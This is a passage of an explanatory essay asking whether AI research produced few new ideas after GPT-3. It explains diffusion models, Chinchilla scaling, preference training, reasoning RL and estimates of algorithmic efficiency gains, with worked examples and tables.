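Morris thought the mechanisms were all much older. Language models learn by minimising a measure of error that goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. The kind of reinforcement learning behind chatbots and reasoning models dates from 1992. So he expected the next breakthrough to come from data that nobody had properly used before, such as readings from robots' sensors or video, of which people upload about 500 hours to YouTube every minute.

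Morris wrote that AI models were still becoming a little smarter, faster and cheaper every year. He also credited researchers with many useful inventions, especially ones that made models cheaper to run.

His list doesn't support the idea that breakthroughs became rarer after 2020, either. The intervals between his four dates are five, five and two years, and two of the four breakthroughs came after GPT-3. One could object that reinforcement learning from human feedback is older than 2022, a date Morris gave only to the best of his knowledge. But if every method with old mathematics counts as old, the transformer wasn't a new idea either, and there was no burst of ideas from 2017 to 2020 to compare the later years with.

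To support the claim about data, Morris described researchers who spent about a year adjusting a different architecture until it roughly matched BERT when trained on the same text. He saw this as a hint that there is an upper limit to what any network can learn from a given dataset. The evidence is weak, because a third design could still do better than both. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with transformers also suggests that architecture can matter even when the data stay the same.

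Some of the signs of a slowdown Morris mentioned were also soon out of date. He pointed to a recent mathematics olympiad exam on which language models had scored only 5%. Before the end of 2025, AI systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level.

### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever divides recent history into research until 2020 and scaling from then until 2025, which sounds like phdead's argument with later dates. In the interview, he explained that scaling attracted companies because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that bought more chips and data knew it would get a better model, but had no such assurance if it told its researchers to discover something.

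He thought this period was ending because the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and because compute had become so large that multiplying it again would achieve less than people hoped. He told Patel that with 100 times more compute, things "would be different, for sure", but he didn't believe everything would be transformed.

Sutskever's deeper complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. He thought this weakness could explain why current models do so well on difficult tests but have much less economic effect than their scores suggest.

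Sutskever said that companies had moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, and repeated a rumour that they now used more compute on the latter. He wasn't sure whether to call this scaling or just a new way to use resources. He also said that his dates were approximate. His periods describe what most of the field was doing, so new methods could appear during the age of scaling without contradicting him.

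He has a stake in this view because his company, Safe Superintelligence, is betting on research. He described it to Patel as "squarely" an age-of-research company. But he helped build OpenAI's early models, so he is not a long-standing skeptic of scaling.

### Marcus, Altman, Chollet and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI and that the field would need new architectures. In 2026 he thought the industry was coming round to his view. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he quotes a talk in which OpenAI's chief executive bet that there was "another new architecture to find" that would be as big a gain as transformers had been over LSTMs.

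This is a smaller concession than Marcus's title suggests. In the words Marcus quotes, Altman predicts that someone can find a better architecture with AI's help, and recommends looking for it. He doesn't say that AGI is impossible without it or that current models have stopped improving. The comparison with LSTMs is also less dramatic than it sounds if, as Noam Shazeer suggested, the transformer mainly made training cheaper. But Altman had ridiculed Marcus's 2022 critique, and Marcus notes that only 14 months before the talk, Altman had claimed that OpenAI already knew how to build AGI. Altman does seem to have become less certain that existing methods are enough.

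Marcus lists other signs that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling, including a delayed model at Meta and Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right". These are weaker evidence, since a company can delay a model or organise itself badly for reasons unrelated to scaling. Marcus also writes that scaling has not produced AGI. That fits his forecast, but it would also fit rapid progress that hadn't reached AGI yet.

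François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI that can solve unfamiliar puzzles, went further than Marcus. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He was criticizing the industry's heavy focus on large language models. There is no good way to check his claim, because it depends on what would have happened if researchers had spent those years on something else. It could be true even if language models improved very quickly, provided that they don't lead to AGI.

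Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). Like Chollet, he is judging whether these models can lead to a distant goal, so a model could double its scores on most tests without changing his mind.

### Three different claims

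Someone can believe that few new ideas have appeared since GPT-3 without believing that progress has slowed or that AGI needs new ideas. However, people often cite all of the views above as evidence that AI is slowing down.

Two other essays show this. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* (2022) observed that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 were "effectively the same architecture, just scaled up", and that most other famous systems used transformers too. phdead could agree with both points, but the essay concluded that there might be no need for any other breakthroughs. *A Bear Case* (2025) expected no known method to reach AGI, yet also expected continued progress from pretraining.

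The table summarises who holds which view. A dash means that the person's statement above leaves the question open.

| | Have there been few new ideas since GPT-3? | Does AGI require new ideas? | Has progress slowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| phdead, 2022 | Yes | — | Yes, in research |
| Morris, 2025 | The mechanisms are old, the data sources new | New data matter more | Abilities still rise steadily |
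| Sutskever, 2025 | Scaling dominated until 2025 | Probably, to generalise as people do | — |
| Marcus, 2022 and 2026 | — | Yes | — |
| Altman, 2026 | — | He expects a major one | — |
| Chollet | — | Probably | Yes, towards AGI |
| LeCun, 2026 | — | Yes | — |
| *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* | Mostly one architecture | Perhaps not | No |
| *A Bear Case* | — | Yes | Continued progress expected |

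Only phdead clearly claims both that the field had run out of new ideas and that progress had slowed as a result. Most of the well-known critics are discussing what AGI will require. If they are right, current methods will stop short of AGI, but that wouldn't show how fast models have improved since 2020 or how many new methods have contributed.

### Is scaling old ideas itself progress?

Some of phdead's critics rejected the distinction between making discoveries and enlarging models. One replied that finding out what big transformers could do was itself a big deal. GPT-3's in-context learning supports this, since nobody could be sure how well it would work without building the model.

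Gwern made the same case at greater length. In 2020, he wrote that GPT-3 showed that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress in their field happens. In 2022, he complained that researchers who had scoffed at GPT-3 had claimed within months to have predicted it all along, and were now dismissing further results as "just" engineering. He thought that if most experts had expected scaling to fail, its success taught them something important.

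He also described rereading old papers by researchers who had the right idea, such as training a single model on several types of data, but lacked the compute to make it work. Their models then lost to slightly improved versions of older networks. Other researchers had put great effort into programs that searched automatically for better network designs. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged this a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. On this account, a good idea may be worth little until somebody has enough compute to test it at the right size.

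phdead partly agreed, and admitted to feeling "a strange joy" whenever a big transformer beat years of specialised work. The disagreement is partly over words, since phdead accepted that the applications would have large effects on the world.

Gwern's case is convincing for the discovery that scaling works, but less so for each later increase in scale, because researchers learn much less from the tenth confirmation of a trend than from the first. Gwern also doesn't answer Garfinkel's concern about cost. A field that needs ever more money for each improvement can keep advancing for a long time, but only if someone keeps funding it.

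## Which new methods came after GPT-3, and how new were they?

phdead's essay described the famous systems of 2022 as large transformers with a few parts added. Four methods that followed GPT-3 put this description to the test: diffusion models, which generate images; a new way to divide compute between parameters and text; training on people's preferences; and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. All four have roots in older work, but so does the transformer.

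### Diffusion models

In June 2020, the month after GPT-3, Ho, Jain and Abbeel, in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), showed that a network trained to remove noise can generate realistic images. They took real pictures, stored as numbers between −1 and 1, and added a little random noise in each of 1,000 steps until almost nothing of the picture was left. A formula gives the result of t steps at once:

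xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is pure noise, and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the paper's settings, the two multipliers are roughly as follows.

| Step | Picture multiplied by | Noise multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

Training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a picture and a step number at random.
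2. Mix the picture with noise, using the formula.
3. Have the network estimate the noise from the mixture and the step number.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the estimated noise and the real noise.

Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5 and its noise is −1. At step 250, the mixture is 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.33. The network receives −0.33 along with the values of all the other pixels, and the correct output for this pixel is its noise, −1. The network can predict the noise well only if it has learned what real pictures look like.

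To generate a picture, the computer starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the computer subtracts a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise, and this repeats 1,000 times. Subtracting all the estimated noise at once would produce a blurred average of many pictures, because pure noise is compatible with almost any picture.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The model scored 13.51 with the standard loss function from probability theory, and 3.17 with a simpler loss function that weights the squared errors equally at every step. Among the earlier models in their comparison that didn't use category labels, the best had scored 3.26.

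The simpler loss puts less weight on pictures with very little noise, so training focuses on the harder, noisier ones. It made the model slightly worse by the usual measure, the probability assigned to real images, but the generated pictures looked much better.

The basic idea of diffusion models dated from 2015, when Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues adapted it from statistical physics. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes the loss that Ho and colleagues used in 2020 as a simplified and reweighted version of the 2015 one. Ho and colleagues also showed that the method was closely related to another technique for generating images from noise. But as far as they knew, they were the first to show that diffusion models could produce high-quality images.

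Their network was mostly convolutional, but it had some self-attention and used the transformer's sine and cosine encodings to represent the step number.

Latent diffusion followed in 2022. It runs the same process on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less compute. Stable Diffusion, which *BGDB* (2024) describes as a variant of this method, generates pictures from text prompts. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists other uses of diffusion models, including video, proteins, new materials and weather forecasts.

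### Dividing a compute budget

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. By early 2022, the largest ordinary transformer had 530 billion parameters but had trained on only 270 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that such models were far too large for their compute budgets.

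The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, trained more than 400 transformers with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways:

1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then found which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each one. Models that were too small or too large both did worse than those in between.
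3. They fitted a formula to the final losses.

The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. If compute is fixed at C = 6ND, adding parameters means training on fewer tokens, so the second term falls and the third rises. Their sum is smallest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)).

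The three methods gave exponents for parameters of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. An exponent of 0.5 means parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.73.

The first method's estimate is that 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP is best spent on 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. If compute grows 100 times from there, an exponent of 0.5 multiplies both by 100^0.5 = 10, while Kaplan and colleagues' exponents multiply the parameters by 100^0.73 ≈ 29 and the tokens by 100^0.27 ≈ 3.5.

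| Compute (FLOP) | Hoffmann and colleagues | Kaplan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Same starting point, for comparison |
| 1.2 × 10²² | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 29 billion parameters, 70 billion tokens |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 830 billion parameters, 240 billion tokens |

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier advice partly to how Kaplan and colleagues had handled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the rate gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model and measured some of the losses partway through, when the rate was still too high. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted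 their estimate of the best split.

To test their own advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters, which left enough compute for

5.76 × 10²³ / (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens

Gopher had trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's release. Chinchilla also took less compute to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

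Only these two large runs were directly comparable, and Chinchilla also used a slightly different tokenizer and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, challenged the original study's confidence intervals. For the third method, the interval for the parameter exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, which is very narrow for a few hundred runs. But the results of all three methods indicated that existing models needed much more text.

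The 20-token rule also minimises only the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that companies expecting many users often train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

Chinchilla corrected a formula from 2020 and introduced no new kind of network. Even so, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gain in training efficiency to that correction and one other change.

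### Learning from human preferences

GPT-3 continued text, which is not always what a user wants. If someone typed "List some ways to clean a kettle", the model might add "List some ways to clean a frying pan", because web pages often contain lists of similar exercises. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained to follow instructions. They did this in three stages:

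1. People wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. People compared several of the model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which ones people would prefer.
3. The language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

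The reward model gives each response a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. If the person does prefer A, training slightly increases the difference between the scores. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score responses that nobody has read, so the language model can be trained on far more examples than people could rate.

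The third stage also penalises the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Without this penalty, the language model might learn to produce strange responses that the reward model scores too highly.

The researchers then asked people to compare responses from different models. People preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The two models had the same architecture, so the improvement came from the additional training. However, people can prefer a response because it is polite or well laid out, so this result does not mean that the smaller model knew more or reasoned better.

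The method goes back to June 2017, the same month the transformer appeared. Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and video games, and used their choices to train a reward model. By 2020, other researchers had also applied the method to summarising text. The new step in 2022 was applying it to a broad range of written instructions. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

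### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A reward model can be wrong, but for some tasks a program can check the answer instead. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code on test cases. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-R1's training relied heavily on rewards from such checks.

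Chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers described in January 2022, had already shown that writing out intermediate steps helps. It is a form of in-context learning in which the model imitates worked solutions given as examples in the prompt. Reasoning models go further because training rewards the chains of thought that lead to correct answers.

OpenAI published few details about o1, so DeepSeek's account is more useful. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, without examples of human reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for following the required format.

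The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward)/standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempts have an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, without anyone having to mark the individual steps.

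If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is partly why the method would have been of little use on GPT-2, which would almost never have solved a difficult maths problem by chance.

On AIME 2024, a maths competition for American secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to over 70% during training. But as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

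1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
2. It used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the model generate many solutions, selected the best, combined them with other kinds of text and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples in total.
4. It used reinforcement learning again on a wider range of tasks, including preference rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

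The last stage resembles InstructGPT's. The main discovery was that simple rewards could train a model to produce long, useful chains of reasoning without human examples to imitate.

### What reasoning training was worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express this gain as an amount of pretraining compute in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's models to pretraining compute and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They then divided that estimate by the compute GPT-4o actually used.

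On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reasoning training improved o1's score about as much as using nine times more pretraining compute would have. Ho and Berg also looked at other benchmarks and at Anthropic's Claude models, and their central estimate was roughly ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. They thought reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the compute used for training, so the gain was large for the compute it required. They thought it was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these benchmarks.

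o1 also writes much longer responses, which complicates the comparison. Switching on extended reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its responses 10 to 20 times longer. Ho and Berg estimated that the additional training and the longer responses contributed about equally to the gain. So the extra compute needed each time someone uses the model offsets part of the saving in training compute.

They also had few models to work with and had to guess which reasoning model came from which base model. The gains were largest in maths and programming, where programs can check answers easily. Models gained little on tests of creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken, and about 10% of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement.

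### Changes inside the transformer

Other changes affect the network itself. In a mixture of experts, a layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A model can then have far more parameters without needing much more compute per token. The idea dates from 1991. In 2017, the transformer beat the previous best single translation model, a recurrent network with experts. By 2021, Google had built transformers with experts that had over a trillion parameters.

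FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, made longer texts practical. It computes the same attention formula as before but in small blocks, so the chip never has to write the full table of scores to its slower memory.

State-space models update a fixed-size memory as they read, much as an LSTM does, but they can process the words of a text in parallel during training. They don't need to store every earlier word separately, but they can't look one up later. *HydraHead* (2026) cites Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from 2026 that combines state-space layers with ordinary attention.

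The developers of open models, which anyone can download, now mostly try to reduce the computing resources that long texts require. As a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in each layer, and this cache grows with every token. Reasoning models generate so much text that the cache can take up a large part of a chip's memory.

The models of 2026 tackle this in several ways:

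- In the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own keys and values, and the other 20 reuse them. Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, calculates that this saves 2.7 gigabytes for a text of 128,000 tokens.
- DeepSeek-V4 combines groups of tokens into single entries. Some layers turn every 128 tokens into one, so a million tokens leave about 7,800 entries. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at this length, the larger version needs 27% of its predecessor's compute per token and 10% of its cache.
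- Kimi K3 replaces ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory in about three-quarters of its layers. It also activates only 16 of 896 experts for each token.

The kind of layer that Kimi K3 uses is Kimi Delta Attention. The report on another model that uses it, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), explains how it updates its memory:

new memory = faded old memory + correction

The correction depends on the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns for the same key. Suppose a text describes a kettle as hot and later as cold. At the second description, the memory returns something like "hot" for "kettle", so the layer writes the difference between "cold" and "hot". The memory then returns "cold". The fading resembles the keep gate of an LSTM, so part of what the transformer removed in 2017 has come back.

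In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI claims that the changes together made scaling about 2.5 times more efficient than in Kimi K2, an earlier model. That figure includes gains from better data and training methods. Similarly, Raschka points out that DeepSeek-V4's developers published no experiment that isolates the effect of its new attention.

DeepSeek also changed the residual connections, which had stayed much the same since 2017. The network carries four vectors past each layer instead of one, and mixes them using learned weights. The weights in each row and column of the mixing matrix must add up to 1, to keep the signal from growing out of control over many layers. In an experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model, the new design added 6.7% to training time.

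Developers show no sign yet of settling on one design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 releases from 14 model families and found that their attention mechanisms remained varied. Even so, a researcher from 2020 would recognise most of the structure. DeepSeek says V4 retains the transformer architecture. Raschka concludes that the basic recipe still comes from the original GPT, and attributes differences in quality largely to data and training.

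### The ideas in one table

The dates below are approximate because researchers often disagree about when an idea began. "Scaled up" means someone applied the idea in a large or widely used model.

| Idea | First published | Scaled up | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention without recurrence | 2016 | 2017–2020 | Parallel training on long texts |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained language model | 2015 | 2018 | One network for many tasks |
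| Scaling laws | 2001 | 2020 | Planning large models from small ones |
| In-context learning | 2019 | 2020 | New tasks from a few examples |
| Diffusion | 2015 | 2020–2022 | Realistic images from text |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2021 | More parameters with little extra compute |
| Growing parameters and data equally | 2022 | 2022 | Smaller models that beat larger ones |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2022 | Chatbots that follow instructions |
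| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | 2022 | Better answers to multi-step problems |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 2022–2023 | Longer texts with less memory |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1992 (learning rule) | 2024–2025 | Reasoning models |
| Fixed-size memory in place of full attention | 2020 | 2025–2026 | Cheaper use of very long texts |

### The same test for both periods

If a method counts as new only when its main components have no close predecessor, few methods after 2020 qualify. Diffusion, learning from preferences and mixtures of experts all predate 2020, and Chinchilla improved an earlier measurement of how to divide training compute between model size and data. Most of the work from 2017 to 2020 also fails this test. Only the transformer's multiple attention heads and scaling factor would count as new, along with almost nothing in GPT-3.

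A method passes a looser test if it let people do something that nobody had shown to be possible. GPT-3's in-context learning passes because its performance surprised even researchers who knew GPT-2 well. Diffusion models pass for the same reason, since they had existed for five years without producing good images, and InstructGPT and R1-Zero also pass. Chinchilla is a less clear case, but it led companies to change how they trained their models, as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws had.

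The claim that only applications followed GPT-3 therefore depends on using the loose test before 2020 and the strict test afterwards. Morris is more consistent, because he applies the strict test to both periods.

Most methods for language models introduced after GPT-3 change what a transformer learns from or how much computation it needs to run, and no other architecture has replaced it. The transformer, introduced in 2017, displaced the leading architecture of its time. If a leap in ideas means a change of that kind, language modelling has not had another since, and GPT-3 wasn't one either.

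The table also gives no evidence that new ideas now arrive faster. It lists four ideas that researchers scaled up in the 35 months to GPT-3 and eight in the 77 months since, which is almost the same rate. But the standard for inclusion is looser for the later period. Including BERT's training task and the Sparse Transformer, for example, would raise the earlier count to six. Diffusion is also a borderline case, since Ho and colleagues must have done most of their work before GPT-3 appeared.

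phdead had less to go on in 2022. Chinchilla and InstructGPT were new at the time, and o1 was more than two years away. But phdead did list Chinchilla among the giant transformers, although its developers had shown that a model a quarter of the size could do better.

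## How much of the gain in training efficiency came from a few ideas?

The Chinchilla correction is one of many changes that let developers get more from the same training compute. Several researchers have tried to estimate the combined gain from all such changes since 2012. Some estimate a factor in the thousands, but most of it may come from just two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Other evidence suggests that much of the recent gain came from better training text.

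### Measuring a saving

Suppose an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5, and a new method needs 2 × 10²⁰. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 4, because the old one needs four times as much compute for the same result.

The gain may depend on how good the model is. In the invented example of methods A and B, B saved nothing at 10 points but saved a factor of about 32 at 55 points. Researchers call an improvement like B scale-dependent, whereas a scale-invariant one would save the same factor at every size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* classifies many past improvements to pretraining as scale-dependent.

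### An estimate from 231 models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and added some tests of their own. They had usable results for 231 models, which they compared by their loss on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank.

They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful every year:

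L = A/(N × e^(a × years))^α + B/(D × e^(b × years))^β

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rates a and b measure how quickly better methods make parameters and tokens more effective. If b were 0.5, one token would be as effective as 1.65 tokens were a year earlier. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add. If parameters became twice as effective every 24 months and tokens every 12 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

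In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this kind of trend from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold saving. Ho and his co-authors called that extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data showed a 10,000-fold saving. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold, so they concluded that scaling had contributed more than better methods.

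To find the transformer's share, they fitted a version of the formula in which switching to a transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. The result was 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2 times more compute, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Factors multiply, so researchers compare their shares using logarithms:

log(7.2)/log(22,000) ≈ 20%

On this estimate, the transformer was worth nearly two years of ordinary progress, and many other improvements made up the remaining 80%.

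Ho and colleagues also checked whether progress had slowed after the transformer. The halving time was slightly shorter after the start of 2018 than before it, whereas phdead's argument implies it should have been longer. But the data were too noisy to rule out a modest change in either direction.

### Whitfill's objection

The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Whitfill (2025) pointed out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could distort the result if a developer's skill affects how much data it uses.

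If the companies with the best methods also train on the most text, statistical estimates of progress in methods will be too low, because some of the gain from better methods will be attributed to the extra text. The estimates could also be too high if a company with much better methods already has the leading model and sees no reason to pay for more text.

In a simulation, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between skill and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warned against taking these exact numbers seriously because they depend on how much companies differ.

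There is some evidence that the bias makes progress look too fast. In controlled experiments, β is about 0.37, while the fit by Ho's team gave about 0.04. If that fit understated the effect of data by a factor of nine, progress in methods could be about nine times slower, with a halving time of roughly six years instead of eight months. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two values could differ for other reasons. Ho's team had attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data.

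The solution he preferred was to run experiments in which researchers control both the methods and the compute.

### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The table shows how much compute each newer component saved in reaching a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's input | Rescaling after the layer | 1.87 |
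| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The 2017 sine and cosine encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a feed-forward layer with gates | GeLU, a simpler version | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling formula | Standard formula | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The 2017 schedule | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying such figures overstates the combined gain. When the researchers reversed the changes to the position encoding, feed-forward layer, rescaling and learning-rate schedule together, the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one, while multiplying the separate figures predicted 3.55. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much the modern engine matters.

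At this small size, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient to train as an LSTM. Including generous estimates for mixtures of experts, better text and better tokenizers brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The explanation Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the transformer saves more as compute increases. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a line to the best results for each. An early-style transformer and an LSTM gave approximately

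transformer: loss − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that even a perfect predictor would have on this text. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger.

With 10¹⁷ FLOP, the transformer gets to within 74.9 × 0.0307 ≈ 2.30 of the minimum. An LSTM needs (39.7/2.30)^(1/0.067) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to get equally close, so the gain is a factor of 29. The table shows the gain for other amounts of compute, calculated the same way.

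| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so every row below the first is an extrapolation. The last row uses the compute that Gundlach's team took as typical of notable models in 2023. GPT-4 used more than a thousand times as much.

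Their own figure for that row is 1,309, which they divide into two factors. If developers split their compute between parameters and text as Kaplan and colleagues had advised, the gain over an LSTM would be a factor of 352. Following the Chinchilla advice instead multiplies that gain by 3.7. This correction also depends on scale. By the same team's formula, it is a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake earlier.

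The scale-invariant changes add another factor of 2.6. That is about what one gets by multiplying the measured 1.33 by 2, the team's estimate for mixtures of experts. The total gain since 2012 is then about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
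| All the scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale (2.55/3.53 ≈ 0.72). The total gain, a factor of 3,360, is between 11 and 12 doublings, and the transformer provides more than eight of them.

Ho and his co-authors credited the transformer with 20% of the gain, using a formula in which its advantage hardly changes with size. If the advantage grows with size, their method would count most of that growth as general progress over time.

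### Progress without a new idea

Suppose a company invents nothing for three years. It trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer each year, but with about four times more compute than the year before. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. If the gain starts at 1,000, the figures are:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
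|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 4,330 | 2 |

Both columns describe the same models. The company's methods seem to improve quickly compared with LSTMs but don't improve at all compared with ordinary transformers, because the LSTM falls further behind at every larger size.

So a rapid fall in the compute needed for a given loss doesn't prove that researchers are finding new methods at the same rate. The finding that progress didn't slow after 2018 is also weaker, because the growing use of compute could have hidden a slowdown in new ideas.

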